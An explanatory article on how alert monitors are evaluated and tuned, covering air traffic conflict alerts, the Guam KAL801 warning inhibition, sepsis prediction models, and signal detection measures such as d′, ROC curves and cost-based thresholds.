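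Pilots and controllers may also respond in ways the tape doesn't record. A pilot may have seen the other aircraft and moved away. Controllers who sit next to each other sometimes resolve a problem in person. Others watch the aircraft before they act. When a controller's first response was an advisory issued after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds. If the aircraft had moved apart within that time, the tape would contain no response, though the controller may have used the alert to decide which pair to watch.

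Controllers were clearly right not to call some of the aircraft. Of the aircraft involved in en-route conflict alerts, 52% had a special status, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights with prearranged manoeuvres. The controllers had usually settled these flights' movements beforehand, so they had no reason to call.

A response doesn't prove that an alert was genuine. Controllers order turns and descents all day, and a routine instruction can end a conflict by coincidence. Allendoerfer and colleagues therefore looked for instructions that were clearly about the conflict, such as those that mentioned the other traffic or used a word like "immediately". Of the 394 aircraft that received a response in a conflict alert, only three got such an instruction as the controller's first move after the alert. Those three come closest to the model case, in which an alert prompts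 a controller to act on a conflict they hadn't noticed. The other first moves after an alert were 104 advisories and 23 instructions that the team could not tie to the conflict.

### Why two studies got 87% and 45%

A year after the report, the same team published a lower estimate. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) called 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 44% of terminal ones unnecessary, exactly the shares that received no response. They no longer counted alerts that controllers had answered in advance, which had made up 25 percentage points of the report's en-route figure.

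In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks instead of voice recordings to judge 497 conflict alerts from five en-route facilities. They found 47% false. The journal version of the study gives 45%.

The two teams' data partly overlap. The FAA funded researchers at Wickens's company, Alion Sciences, and at New Mexico State University to examine conflict alerts using the data that Allendoerfer and colleagues had gathered. Both studies cover five en-route facilities, probably the same five. But the voice analysis included only 231 en-route conflict alerts, so at least 266 of the 497 were not part of it.

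Wickens and colleagues studied only en-route traffic, so their 45% should be compared with the FAA study's en-route figure of 87%. Up to 25 of the 42 points between them, or about 60% of the gap, come from counting alerts that sounded after the controller had already acted. Judged by trajectory, such an alert can be true, because the aircraft may have been on course to lose separation until the controller acted. If some of these alerts were also false by trajectory, the definition explains fewer than 25 points.

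This still leaves a gap of at least 17 percentage points between 62% unanswered and 45% false. Differences in definition may also explain some of it. Two military jets in formation really are closer than the normal minimum, so an alert about them looks true on a radar track, but no controller needs to answer it. The sample may matter too, because Allendoerfer and colleagues deliberately sought out the sectors and hours with the most alerts, where a single traffic pattern that repeatedly sets off the monitor would strongly affect the results.

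The 45% is the better guide for an engineer who wants to know how often the monitor's prediction was wrong, while the 87%, despite its rough arithmetic, is closer to what a manager needs when asking how often controllers got nothing useful from an alert. Tang reports that 85% of the terminal system's conflict alerts were false. That figure isn't directly comparable with the FAA study's 81%, which includes real conflicts that a controller was already resolving, because Tang doesn't count those as false alerts.

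### Asking experts and operators

Expert reviewers can take more into account than a rule about silence or duration. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts that a West African control centre's system had raised over 11 months. They classed 313 (99.4%) as false, although the abstract gives 99.9%. One cause was that the system misaligned position data from different sensors. When a fault like that triggers an alert, experts don't have to guess what would have happened without intervention, because the reported conflict never existed.

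Real conflicts are harder to judge. Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that people who watch a replay may have their own ideas about what should have happened. A reviewer also knows that the aircraft passed safely, which can make the danger look smaller than it did at the time.

Only the operator can report what he or she intended. Controllers may forget or misremember their reasons, so Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend asking as soon as possible after the alert and keeping the research separate from any formal investigation. The separation matters because answering "I had already seen it" makes the controller look good and leads to a genuine alert being classified as a nuisance. The answer is even less reliable if the operator has something to hide, as a thief copying files does.

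*Deactivation of Safety Nets* (2025), a working paper from IFATCA, the international air traffic controllers' federation, argues that controllers should help define nuisance alerts. They know which approach paths set off pointless warnings, and radar tracks don't record this. But a definition that relies on controllers' reports also needs some outside check on what they had noticed.

In simulations, researchers can stage a conflict, interview the controller straight afterwards and track where the controller looks. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest comparing how often the controller looks at an aircraft before and after the alert. Frequent glances beforehand suggest that the controller was at least partly aware of the problem. If the controller looked at the aircraft no more than at any other before the alert, the controller probably learned of the problem from the alert.

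### Traffic without controllers

Researchers can also construct traffic in which nobody prevented the conflicts. In *Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee used almost eight hours of radar tracks recorded at the Indianapolis en-route centre in May 1999. Controllers had kept the aircraft apart, so the recording contained few losses of separation for a monitor to predict. The researchers therefore shifted the tracks in time so that aircraft that had passed safely could now conflict. They chose shifts that matched the number and geometry of conflicts in a simulation of the same flights without controllers. This gave them 546 known losses of separation against which to check each alert.

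They then tested a simple monitor that assumed each aircraft would keep its current course and speed. It missed many conflicts and raised many false alerts, even when predicting less than five minutes ahead. More than half of the conflicts and near approaches came shortly after a change of route or altitude, so much of the error in short-term predictions came from not knowing the flight plans. In longer-term predictions, errors in the measured position and speed grew so large that missing plans made less difference. *Aircraft conflict detection methods*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, also shifts recorded tracks in time to undo the effect of human intervention.

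Shifted traffic has its own bias. The aircraft still make the turns that controllers ordered on the day, but the traffic those turns were meant to avoid may now be somewhere else, so a turn can create or end a conflict by chance. Shifted traffic also has no controller, so the method can show that a conflict was coming but not whether a controller would already have been handling it without the alert.

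### Hit but late, false alert but early

Knowing the outcome doesn't settle whether the alert came at a useful moment. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, argue that the standard theory behind the table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections is incomplete for air traffic control, because controllers sometimes act before an alert and sometimes wait for more information after it.

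A conflict monitor has to decide before the outcome is known. In simplified form, it projects both aircraft forward and raises an alert if

$$\min_{0 \le t \le T} D(t) \le D_{\text{sep}}$$

Here *D*(*t*) is the projected distance between the aircraft *t* seconds from now, *D*<sub>sep</sub> is the distance needed for safety, and *T* is the look-ahead time. *T* must be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, read the display, decide and speak, and for the pilot to answer and the aircraft to move.

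If a real conflict triggers an alert too late for the controller to prevent a loss of separation, Allendoerfer and colleagues call the alert "hit but late". It counts as a hit and may still help to prevent a collision, but it has not served its main purpose. Some late hits are unavoidable. For example, no monitor could predict that one of two aircraft landing safely on closely spaced parallel runways would suddenly swerve towards the other.

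The aircraft due to turn in 12 seconds produces the opposite error, a "false alert but early". The monitor would not have issued an alert if it could have waited for the turn.

Suppose the two aircraft would lose separation in 40 seconds if both flew straight on. With a look-ahead time of 40 seconds, the monitor raises an alert immediately, 12 seconds before the turn, and the alert is false. With a look-ahead time of 20 seconds, the earliest alert would come 20 seconds from now. By then the aircraft has been turning for eight seconds, the radar has probably registered the new course, and no alert sounds.

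Now suppose that the pilot forgets to turn. The 40-second setting gives the controller 40 seconds to deal with a genuine conflict. The 20-second setting gives only 20, but the average exchange with a pilot takes about 11 seconds and the aircraft may need another 10 to respond. The controller also needs time to notice the alert and think, so the alert would be a hit but late. When the alert is due, the aircraft looks the same on radar whether the pilot will turn or forget.

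Shortening the look-ahead time gives fewer early false alerts but more late hits. The FAA's terminal system looks 40 seconds ahead, and a preliminary field study in 2018 suggested that 30 or 35 seconds might reduce nuisance alerts without compromising safety. According to the FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs*, nobody had hard data, so the agency ran an eight-week simulation in which controllers didn't know which setting was in use. The experts Tang consulted considered 40 seconds adequate for a terminal controller to respond to a potential conflict. If controllers need that long, a shorter setting would give them too little time.

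### Sepsis alerts after the doctor has noticed

Hospitals have a similar problem with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with antibiotics and fluids. Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic that calculates each patient's risk from the electronic health record every 20 minutes. Patients officially have sepsis once their measurements meet set criteria, but doctors often suspect it and start tests or treatment earlier. An alert that comes after the doctor has acted but before the criteria are met gives the doctor no new information, like a conflict alert about aircraft that the controller has already told to turn.

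Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's success came from such predictions. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

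They then scored the same model three times, each time using the highest risk score up to a different cut-off time. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
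| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, precision was about the same as the base rate, so a nurse who received one of these early alerts learned almost nothing about whether the patient would develop sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to label leakage. A model that uses doctors' orders as inputs can detect that a doctor suspects sepsis and then get credit for predicting it. Length of stay probably inflates the 0.87 as well. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours, compared with 86 for the others, so the model had about three times as long to give a patient with sepsis a high score.

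The strictest test may underrate the model. A lactate test was the first sign of treatment in 47.1% of sepsis stays, and a doctor who orders one may only be considering sepsis as one possibility. An alert an hour later could still speed up the antibiotics. The model also has less data that early in the stay. When Kamran and colleagues ignored the tests and moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55. That is still close to chance, so the model performs poorly with either cut-off.

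These results describe an old version of Epic's algorithm. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, reported that Epic has since updated it to version 2.0 and that the update still needed checking. The same article quotes researchers who found that raising a sepsis model's alert threshold reduced false positives but led to too many misses and later detection. The controllers' alerts involve the same trade-off, but it depends on the look-ahead time instead of a risk threshold.

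The official onset of sepsis is a poor stand-in for the moment when a patient needs help. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use to train their models. By that average, an alert three hours before the official onset would count as an early warning even though it came four hours after the clinicians would have started treatment. The true gap could be smaller, because clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than on a busy ward.

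## Telling the monitor what is intended, and suppressing alerts

Many needless alerts occur because the monitor has no data about what somebody planned to do. An organisation can feed the plan into the monitor, or it can switch alerts off where it knows that intended behaviour triggers them. Either remedy can also suppress a genuine alert.

### The turn signal

The most familiar example is the lane-departure warning in cars. A camera tracks the lane markings, and the car beeps or shakes the steering wheel when it is about to cross one. If the turn signal for that side is on, the car gives no warning, because the driver presumably means to change lanes.

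Drivers already signal for other road users, so the monitor gets this information without any extra effort from them. The signal also comes before the manoeuvre and usually switches itself off afterwards. But after a gentle lane change it may keep flashing, and if the driver then falls asleep and drifts to that side, no warning sounds. A driver who changes lanes without signalling only gets a needless warning.

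### Cleared and selected flight levels

Air traffic controllers tell pilots which altitude to climb or descend to, and in many control centres they also type this cleared flight level into the computer. According to *Reference STCA System*, EUROCONTROL's (2009) technical guide to short term conflict alert, if the monitor doesn't use this level, the most common alert is for an aircraft that is about to level off safely above or below another.

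Suppose an aircraft at 19,000 feet is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, and the controller has cleared it to 20,000 feet. Another aircraft is flying level at 21,000 feet, and the rules require 1,000 feet between them. A straight-line projection has the climbing aircraft passing 20,000 feet in 30 seconds, so the monitor raises an alert. With the cleared level as an input, the projected altitude becomes

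$$z(t) = \min(z_0 + vt,\; z_{\text{cleared}})$$

where *z*<sub>0</sub> is the current altitude and *v* the rate of climb. The projected climb stops at 20,000 feet and no alert sounds.

EUROCONTROL estimates that the entries can reduce alerts by up to 90%, depending on the traffic, the monitor's settings and how controllers use the entries. They can also make some warnings earlier. If a controller clears two aircraft to the same level, the monitor can detect the conflict sooner than it could from the aircraft's current movements.

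Using the cleared level can delay the alert if the pilot mishears the instruction and keeps climbing. Without the cleared level, the alert comes about 30 seconds before the aircraft get too close. A monitor that uses it projects that the aircraft will level off, so the alert can sound only after the aircraft has passed 20,000 feet. A mistyped or outdated entry can also delay an alert. EUROCONTROL therefore doesn't recommend for or against using the cleared level, but advises considering it only where controllers already have to enter it for another purpose.

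Many aircraft can also transmit the selected flight level, the altitude the pilot has dialled in. This is closer to what the aircraft will do. If the pilot misheard and dialled 22,000 feet, the computer can compare the setting with the controller's entry and flag the mismatch before the aircraft reaches 20,000 feet. A European research project, described in *Final Project Report*, found that combining the selected level with the aircraft's rate of turn was the most promising way to use such data in conflict alerts. A pilot flying by hand can still overshoot the selected level.

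Engineers can also delay an alert to give a planned manoeuvre time to show up on radar. EUROCONTROL's design includes a test that projects both aircraft straight ahead for a set reaction time, then simulates four manoeuvres, in which one aircraft turns left or right while the other flies on. If any of the four would keep them far enough apart, the monitor can hold the alert back until the next radar update and test again. The test needs no intention data, but the alert will come too late if people take longer to react than the engineers assumed.

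### Entries that lag behind the traffic

In the FAA study of alerts and voice recordings, Allendoerfer and colleagues considered asking controllers to enter every instruction they give. Controllers who handle aircraft between airports already enter changes of route and altitude. Controllers near airports normally don't, and they don't record landing clearances either.

The team rejected the idea because controllers in heavy traffic concentrate on keeping aircraft apart and talking to pilots, and put off typing. The monitor's data would then be most out of date when a genuine alert is most likely. The team based this argument on how controllers work and did not measure the delay. The argument also applies less to entries that controllers must make anyway, which is the condition EUROCONTROL sets.

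Allendoerfer and colleagues hoped that data links would remove the extra work. If a controller sends an instruction to the cockpit as a digital message instead of speaking it, the monitor can read the same message. Aircraft could also broadcast that they are turning, so the monitor would not have to infer it from several radar updates. The team wanted researchers to check whether these systems would reduce nuisance alerts and whether they would create new kinds. Even a perfect link would not carry a controller's plan until the controller sent it as an instruction.

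### Formation flying at Semmerzake

Controllers at Semmerzake, the Belgian military air traffic control centre, kept their conflict monitor switched off most of the time, according to a hazard assessment by EUROCONTROL (2009). IFATCA (2024) reports that nuisance alerts have caused some air traffic control providers to deactivate their safety systems completely.

Semmerzake's aircraft fly in formation, practise dogfights and make sharp turns in training areas next to civil airways. In a formation, usually only the leader transmits an identity code and altitude, and the other pilots turn their transponders off. The tracking software often can't distinguish aircraft that fly so close together, so it creates split tracks, in which one aircraft appears as two. If one aircraft in a pair reported no altitude, the monitor assumed it could be at any height and checked only the horizontal distance.

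The monitor also predicted five minutes ahead. EUROCONTROL (2009), in *Optimisation of STCA for ATCC Semmerzake*, says that predictions from radar data alone are generally reliable for two minutes at most, and suggests that even two minutes may be too long for aircraft that manoeuvre so much.

In 2006, engineers built a model of the monitor and ran it on 71 minutes of recorded tracks. About half came from periods that the centre had picked out because they contained formations or nuisance alerts. The rest came from an exercise in which two F-16 fighters re-enacted known problems. The counts therefore show which changes remove which alerts, but not how often alerts occur on an ordinary day. With a five-minute look-ahead time, the model raised 339 alerts:

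| Type of alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Separate aircraft, both reporting altitude | 141 |
| Separate aircraft, one reporting no altitude | 126 |
| Aircraft flying in formation | 35 |
| Split track | 33 |
| Aircraft joining a formation | 3 |
| Aircraft leaving a formation | 1 |

Formations and split tracks caused only a fifth of the alerts, but those alerts lasted a long time. The formation alerts added up to 48 minutes and the split-track alerts to 15 minutes, in recordings of 71 minutes.

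Split-track alerts are false and formation alerts are nuisances, but the engineers sometimes struggled to tell them apart, even on replay. Since controllers wanted neither, the engineers decided that the difference didn't matter and wrote two overlapping rules.

The split-track rule suppresses an alert if one of the tracks appeared within the last five seconds or so, the two tracks are less than two nautical miles apart, and either they have the same identity code or at least one has none.

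The formation rule multiplies five weights, for identity codes, distance, heading, speed and height. It suppresses the alert if the product is at least 1. A simple checklist would reject a formation whenever one measurement fell outside its limit, for example in a tight turn, whereas the product allows the other measurements to make up for it. Applied to four invented pairs, the recommended weights give these scores:

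| | Wingman and leader | The same pair in a tight turn | Fighter crossing an airliner's path | Two unrelated aircraft on similar courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity codes | one missing: 1.2 | one missing: 1.2 | unrelated: 0.9 | unrelated: 0.9 |
| Distance | 1 mile: 1.5 | 1 mile: 1.5 | 2 miles: 0.9 | 3 miles: 0.5 |
| Difference in heading | 10°: 1.4 | 50°: 0.5 | 60°: 0.5 | 10°: 1.4 |
| Difference in speed | 20 knots: 1.6 | 20 knots: 1.6 | 100 knots: 0.4 | 20 knots: 1.6 |
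| Difference in height | unknown: 1.0 | unknown: 1.0 | 1,000 feet: 0.7 | 20 feet: 1.6 |
| **Score** | **4.0** | **1.4** | **0.1** | **1.6** |
| Alert suppressed? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

On the recordings, the two rules together removed almost every alert they were written for:

| Type of alert | Neither rule | Split-track rule | Formation rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split track | 33 | 3 | 13 | 1 |
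| Formation | 35 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Joining a formation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaving a formation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

None of the other 267 alerts disappeared, and EUROCONTROL concluded that the rules were very unlikely to suppress a wanted alert. But 71 minutes is little evidence for that, and the last column of invented pairs shows how the rules could suppress one. Two unrelated aircraft that drift together at the same height, on similar courses and at similar speeds, meet the rule's criteria for a formation.

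The suppression could also continue after the reason for it had ended. Once either rule had identified a pair, it silenced their alerts for as long as they stayed close enough for the monitor to compare them, even if they broke formation and then turned towards each other. The formation rule had a setting to silence alerts only while the pair still looked like a formation, but it was off in the recommended values. The hazard assessment recommended adding logic to detect when a formation or split track had ended.

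### Shorter look-ahead times and assumed altitudes

With both rules in place, the engineers changed the monitor's other settings. Each distance is the horizontal separation below which the monitor predicts a conflict.

| Settings | Both report altitude | One reports no altitude | Total alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles, 300 seconds | 61 | 92 | 153 |
| 5 miles, 120 seconds | 28 | 58 | 86 |
| 5 miles, 60 seconds | 15 | 33 | 48 |
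| 4.5 miles and 100 seconds, or 3 miles and 65 seconds if one reports no altitude | 19 | 27 | 46 |
| Settings that vary by area, plus assumed altitudes | 11 | 14 | 25 |

Subtracting the suppressed alerts from 339 leaves 270, but this series starts at 153, and EUROCONTROL doesn't explain the difference, so we can't say that the whole package cut alerts from 339 to 25. Within the series, cutting the look-ahead time from five minutes to two removed 44% of the alerts, though part of that reduction came from lowering the vertical limit from 1,000 to 800 feet at the same time.

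The last row adds information about what aircraft normally do in each area. The monitor looks 65 seconds ahead for a fighter deep inside a training area and an airliner in the airway, but 85 seconds if the fighter is near the edge and might be leaving. It also assumes that slow aircraft that report no altitude are flying no higher than 9,000 feet if they have no identity code or one typical of light aircraft. Controllers were already making that assumption, and adding it to the monitor accounted for 13 of the 21 alerts that disappeared in this step.

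The engineers judged seven of the 46 alerts to be wanted, and this step kept all seven. Precision rose from 15% to 28%. But because the sample is so small, the true share of wanted alerts that the step removes could be as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level. EUROCONTROL gives no similar count for the earlier steps, so shortening the look-ahead time may already have removed some wanted alerts.

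Two more changes might have removed another seven alerts. One was to give each wingman the leader's altitude in the monitor's calculations. The other was to assign special identity codes to aircraft in training and suppress alerts between them inside set areas, which would have required new procedures at the centre. All these results come from the model, and EUROCONTROL recommended testing the changes on more recordings before using them in live operation.

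### The silenced warning at Guam

Semmerzake's rules depended on how a pair of aircraft behaved, whereas at Guam the FAA silenced alerts across a whole area, regardless of how the aircraft in it behaved.

The island's approach radar had a low-altitude warning that covered a radius of 55 nautical miles. To reduce nuisance alerts, the FAA installed software that inhibited the warning within 54 miles of the radar. This left a ring one mile wide over the open sea, less than 4% of the original area. The change, which the FAA designed as a temporary solution, took effect in February 1995. That July, FAA evaluators noted the inhibition as an informational item that required no correction. New software in 1996 kept the inhibition, and the next evaluation report, in April 1997, didn't mention it.

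On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, approached Guam at night in rain. The radio beam that normally guides pilots down to the runway was out of service. The captain descended too early and the aircraft hit a hill, killing 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*.

The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the crew and named the FAA's inhibition of the warning as a contributing factor. According to the board's findings, reproduced in FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the warning would have sounded about 64 seconds before impact. The board judged this long enough for the radar controller to call the tower, the tower to call the crew and the crew to avoid the hill. A separate monitor for en-route traffic was still working, but it used different rules and made no sound. Its warning appeared on a screen about six seconds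 before impact.

The board's finding that there was time to prevent the crash does not prove that the warning would have prevented it. Shortly before impact, the captain failed to react properly to an automatic altitude callout in the cockpit and to the first officer's call to abandon the approach. He might have been just as slow to act on a call from the tower, although that call would have come earlier and he might have taken it more seriously.

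The FAA restored the full warning 17 days after the crash, once it had adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alerts a day. At that rate, leaving the warning on for the two and a half years before the crash would have produced roughly 16,000 nuisance alerts, as well as the genuine alert for flight 801. It was reasonable to want fewer nuisance alerts, but inhibiting the warning also removed the genuine one. Until the crash, the approach monitor would have seemed to perform very well, because its log would have shown hardly any needless alerts and no misses.

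### Suppression that ends when the situation worsens

Allendoerfer and colleagues still favoured suppression. They acknowledged that keeping every alert on seems safer, since a miss does far more harm than a needless alert, but argued that where nuisance alerts are very common, not suppressing them may be the greater risk. Controllers could already suppress an alert by hand but had little reason to, since many alerts ended quickly anyway and a suppressed alert might not come back if the situation became dangerous. Controllers and supervisors also feared blame if an error followed.

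The team proposed suppressing alerts with something like a snooze button. A controller can silence an alert about two aircraft that the monitor predicts will lose separation in 75 seconds. The alert returns if it is still active 20 seconds later, or if the predicted loss is only 45 seconds away. The controller can't silence an alert if the predicted loss is already that close when the alert first appears.

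Suppression areas could work the same way. In another of the team's examples, the monitor gives no alert when a conflict between two aircraft landing on closely spaced parallel runways is 75 seconds away, but does when it is 25 seconds away. If Guam's suppression had included such a limit, some warning about flight 801 would still have sounded.

However, the warning would have come less than 64 seconds before impact, and the limit has to leave enough time to act. With a limit of 25 seconds, the controller has only two to four seconds to notice the alert and decide what to do, because talking to the pilot and starting a climb take 21 to 23 seconds. At Guam, the radar controller would also have had to call the tower first.

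A snooze based on time to a conflict would not have helped much at Semmerzake. Aircraft in formation are already closer than the normal minimum, so their alert would meet the stricter condition from the start and nobody could silence it. The suppression there would have to end on a different sign of danger, such as the aircraft breaking formation and then converging.

Sometimes correcting the monitor's data is better than suppressing alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues transcribed a conversation in which a pilot asked why flying the published approach set off low-altitude alerts. The controller answered that the minimum altitudes stored for the area around the airport were wrong, and didn't know whether anyone would ever fix them.

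### Missing, wrong and dishonest declarations

If an operator declares nothing, the monitor works as it would without intention data. A harmless plan may trigger a needless alert, but real hazards still trigger alerts. A wrong declaration is more dangerous because it can suppress an alert about a real hazard.

| Declaration | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the plan is harmless | A driver changes lanes without signalling | Nuisance alert |
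| None, and the hazard is real | A sleepy driver drifts out of the lane | Hit |
| Honest, but not followed | A pilot climbs through the cleared level | Late alert or miss |
| Mistyped or out of date | A turn signal is still flashing | Miss, or sometimes a needless alert |
| Dishonest | A thief registers a download as a backup | Miss |

Even accurate, up-to-date plans can conflict. During the F-16 exercise, the military and civil controllers had agreed the altitude at which a fighter would cross an airway. The military controller then climbed the fighter by 1,000 feet to avoid a conflict, and the civil controller did the same with the civil aircraft. The military controller finally turned the fighter away. Staff at Semmerzake thought the alert could count as wanted, although both controllers had a sensible plan.

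Suppressing alerts changes the scores in the example of the million sessions, where the monitor flagged 95 of 100 harmful sessions, along with 9,000 legitimate downloads and 999 sessions affected by a logging fault. Suppose the company lets staff register large downloads in advance and suppresses alerts about the registered ones.

| | Hits | Needless alerts | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
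| No registration | 95 | 9,999 | 95% | 0.9% |
| Staff register 80% of legitimate downloads | 95 | 2,799 | 95% | 3.3% |
| Staff register 90% of legitimate downloads | 95 | 1,899 | 95% | 4.8% |
| The same, but 50 of the 95 flagged thieves register too | 45 | 1,899 | 45% | 2.3% |

Precision falls when staff forget to register, but the hit rate stays at 95%. If thieves register, the hit rate falls by more than half, and the company would hardly notice from its alert log, which would contain 1,944 alerts instead of 1,994.

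The company could record the suppressed alerts and investigate a random sample, but with 50 thefts among 8,150 suppressed alerts, a reviewer would have to open about 163 for each theft found. It is more efficient to check each declaration against a source the operator doesn't control, such as a manager who confirms a backup or a user who confirms authorising an AI agent's action. Comparing the cockpit setting with the controller's entry works the same way. The comparison reveals a misheard instruction because two people made the entries separately, but the entries would still match if the controller gave the wrong altitude and the pilot dialled it in correctly.

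## Signal detection measures and the cost of errors

Registering downloads in advance gave the monitor information it had lacked, which removed thousands of needless alerts without losing a hit, as long as everyone was honest. Raising the score at which the monitor alerts also cuts needless alerts, and requires no new information, but it loses some hits. Signal detection theory measures these two kinds of change separately. According to *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000), engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for receivers that had to pick out radio signals from noise, and psychologists extended it to human perception.

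### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose the monitor in the million-session example gives each session a suspicion score. The scores of harmless sessions form a bell curve (a normal distribution). The scores of harmful sessions form another with the same spread but a higher average, and the two curves overlap. The monitor raises an alert when a score is above a threshold. The hit rate *h* is the share of harmful sessions that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless sessions that do.

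Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the threshold. Both follow from the two rates:

$$d' = z(h) - z(f) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(h) + z(f)}{2}$$

Here *z*(*q*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *q* of the area to its left. For a hit rate of 0.95, *z* is 1.64, and for a false-alarm rate of 0.01 it is −2.33. These values give a *d′* of about 3.97 and a *c* of about 0.34. The positive *c* means the threshold is on the harmful side of the midpoint, so the monitor is slightly biased towards not raising an alert.

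Moving the threshold changes *c* and leaves *d′* alone. These three settings all have a *d′* of 3.97:

| *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Needless alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 | 99% | 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.34 | 95% | 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1.89 | 54% | 0.005% | 54 | 50% |

The company can make half of its alerts genuine by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses 46 of the 100 harmful sessions. New information changes *d′* itself. When staff registered 90% of their legitimate downloads, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.19% and the hit rate stayed at 95%, so *d′* rose to 4.54. When 50 thieves also registered their downloads, *d′* fell to 2.77, below its original value.

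A high *d′* does not guarantee useful alerts when hazards are rare. *Framework for Evaluation of Human-System Issues with ASDE-X* (Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari, 2002) describes a hypothetical airport runway monitor with a *d′* of about 6.2. At the rate of runway incursions at American airports, only 5 of its 1,005 alerts would be real.

The figures also depend on the assumption that scores follow bell curves. A tester can check a false-alarm rate of 1% on a few thousand harmless cases, but the 0.005% rate in the last row of the table comes from the far tail of the harmless curve, where the distribution of real scores may be quite different.

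### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's hit rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing produces a diagonal line, and a better monitor's curve bends towards the top left corner. The curve shows the trade-off between misses and false alarms as the threshold changes. In an analysis by the engineer James Kuchar, a ground-proximity warning on the Boeing 767 had a fairly high false-alarm rate in steep terrain, and a stricter threshold would have lowered that rate but caused more misses.

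Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it (AUROC), the measure used in the sepsis study. Even with an area of 0.9975, where 1 is perfect, the monitor of the million sessions ranks an average of about 2,500 harmless sessions, or 0.25% of them, above each harmful one.

The area also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Nine-tenths of the plot's width covers false-alarm rates above 10%, which here would mean at least 100,000 needless alerts. Two monitors can have the same area but perform very differently at the low false-alarm rates that matter. For example, a rival monitor might rank every harmful session among the top 0.5% of harmless ones, spread evenly through that range. Its area would also be 0.9975. The original monitor would raise fewer needless alerts than the rival to catch half of the harmful sessions (36 versus 2,500), but more to catch 95% of them (9,999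 versus 4,750).

### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Choosing between those monitors, or between two thresholds on one of them, requires a price for each kind of error. Let *p* be the base rate, and let *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) and *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) be the heights of the harmful and harmless curves at score *x*. An alert is a mistake if the session is harmless, and silence is a mistake if it is harmful. For sessions with score *x*, the expected costs are proportional to

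$$\text{alert: } (1-p)\,f_0(x)\,C_{\text{needless}} \qquad\qquad \text{silence: } p\,f_1(x)\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

The monitor should alert whenever an alert is cheaper than silence, which rearranges to

$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{\text{needless}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as common the score is among harmful sessions as among harmless ones. With a base rate of 0.0001 and a miss 1,000 times as bad as a needless alert, the right side is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. For bell curves of equal spread, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is *e* to the power *d′c*. This gives 3.9 for the company's present threshold, which is below 10, so the threshold should be stricter.

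| A miss costs as much as | Alert above a likelihood ratio of | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Needless alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 needless alerts | 100 | 80% | 0.08% | 830 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 needless alerts | 10 | 92% | 0.5% | 5,150 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 needless alerts | 1 | 98% | 2.4% | 23,500 | 0.4% |

At the middle weighting, where a miss counts as much as 1,000 needless alerts, the best threshold gives up three hits and avoids about 4,850 needless alerts, or roughly 1,600 for each extra miss. That threshold is right despite its low precision, with more than 98% of the alerts still needless. A session exactly at the threshold has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful, which is just enough to justify an alert at this weighting.

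The improvement is modest, though. With all errors counted in needless alerts, the total falls from about 15,000 to 13,100. Registering 90% of legitimate downloads reduces it to 6,900 without changing the threshold, provided staff are honest. The choice between the two monitors with equal areas also depends on how heavily a miss is weighted. If a miss counts as 100 needless alerts, the original monitor at its best threshold has the lower total, at 2,900 against 5,000. If a miss counts as 1,000, the rival has the lower total, at 5,000 against 13,100.

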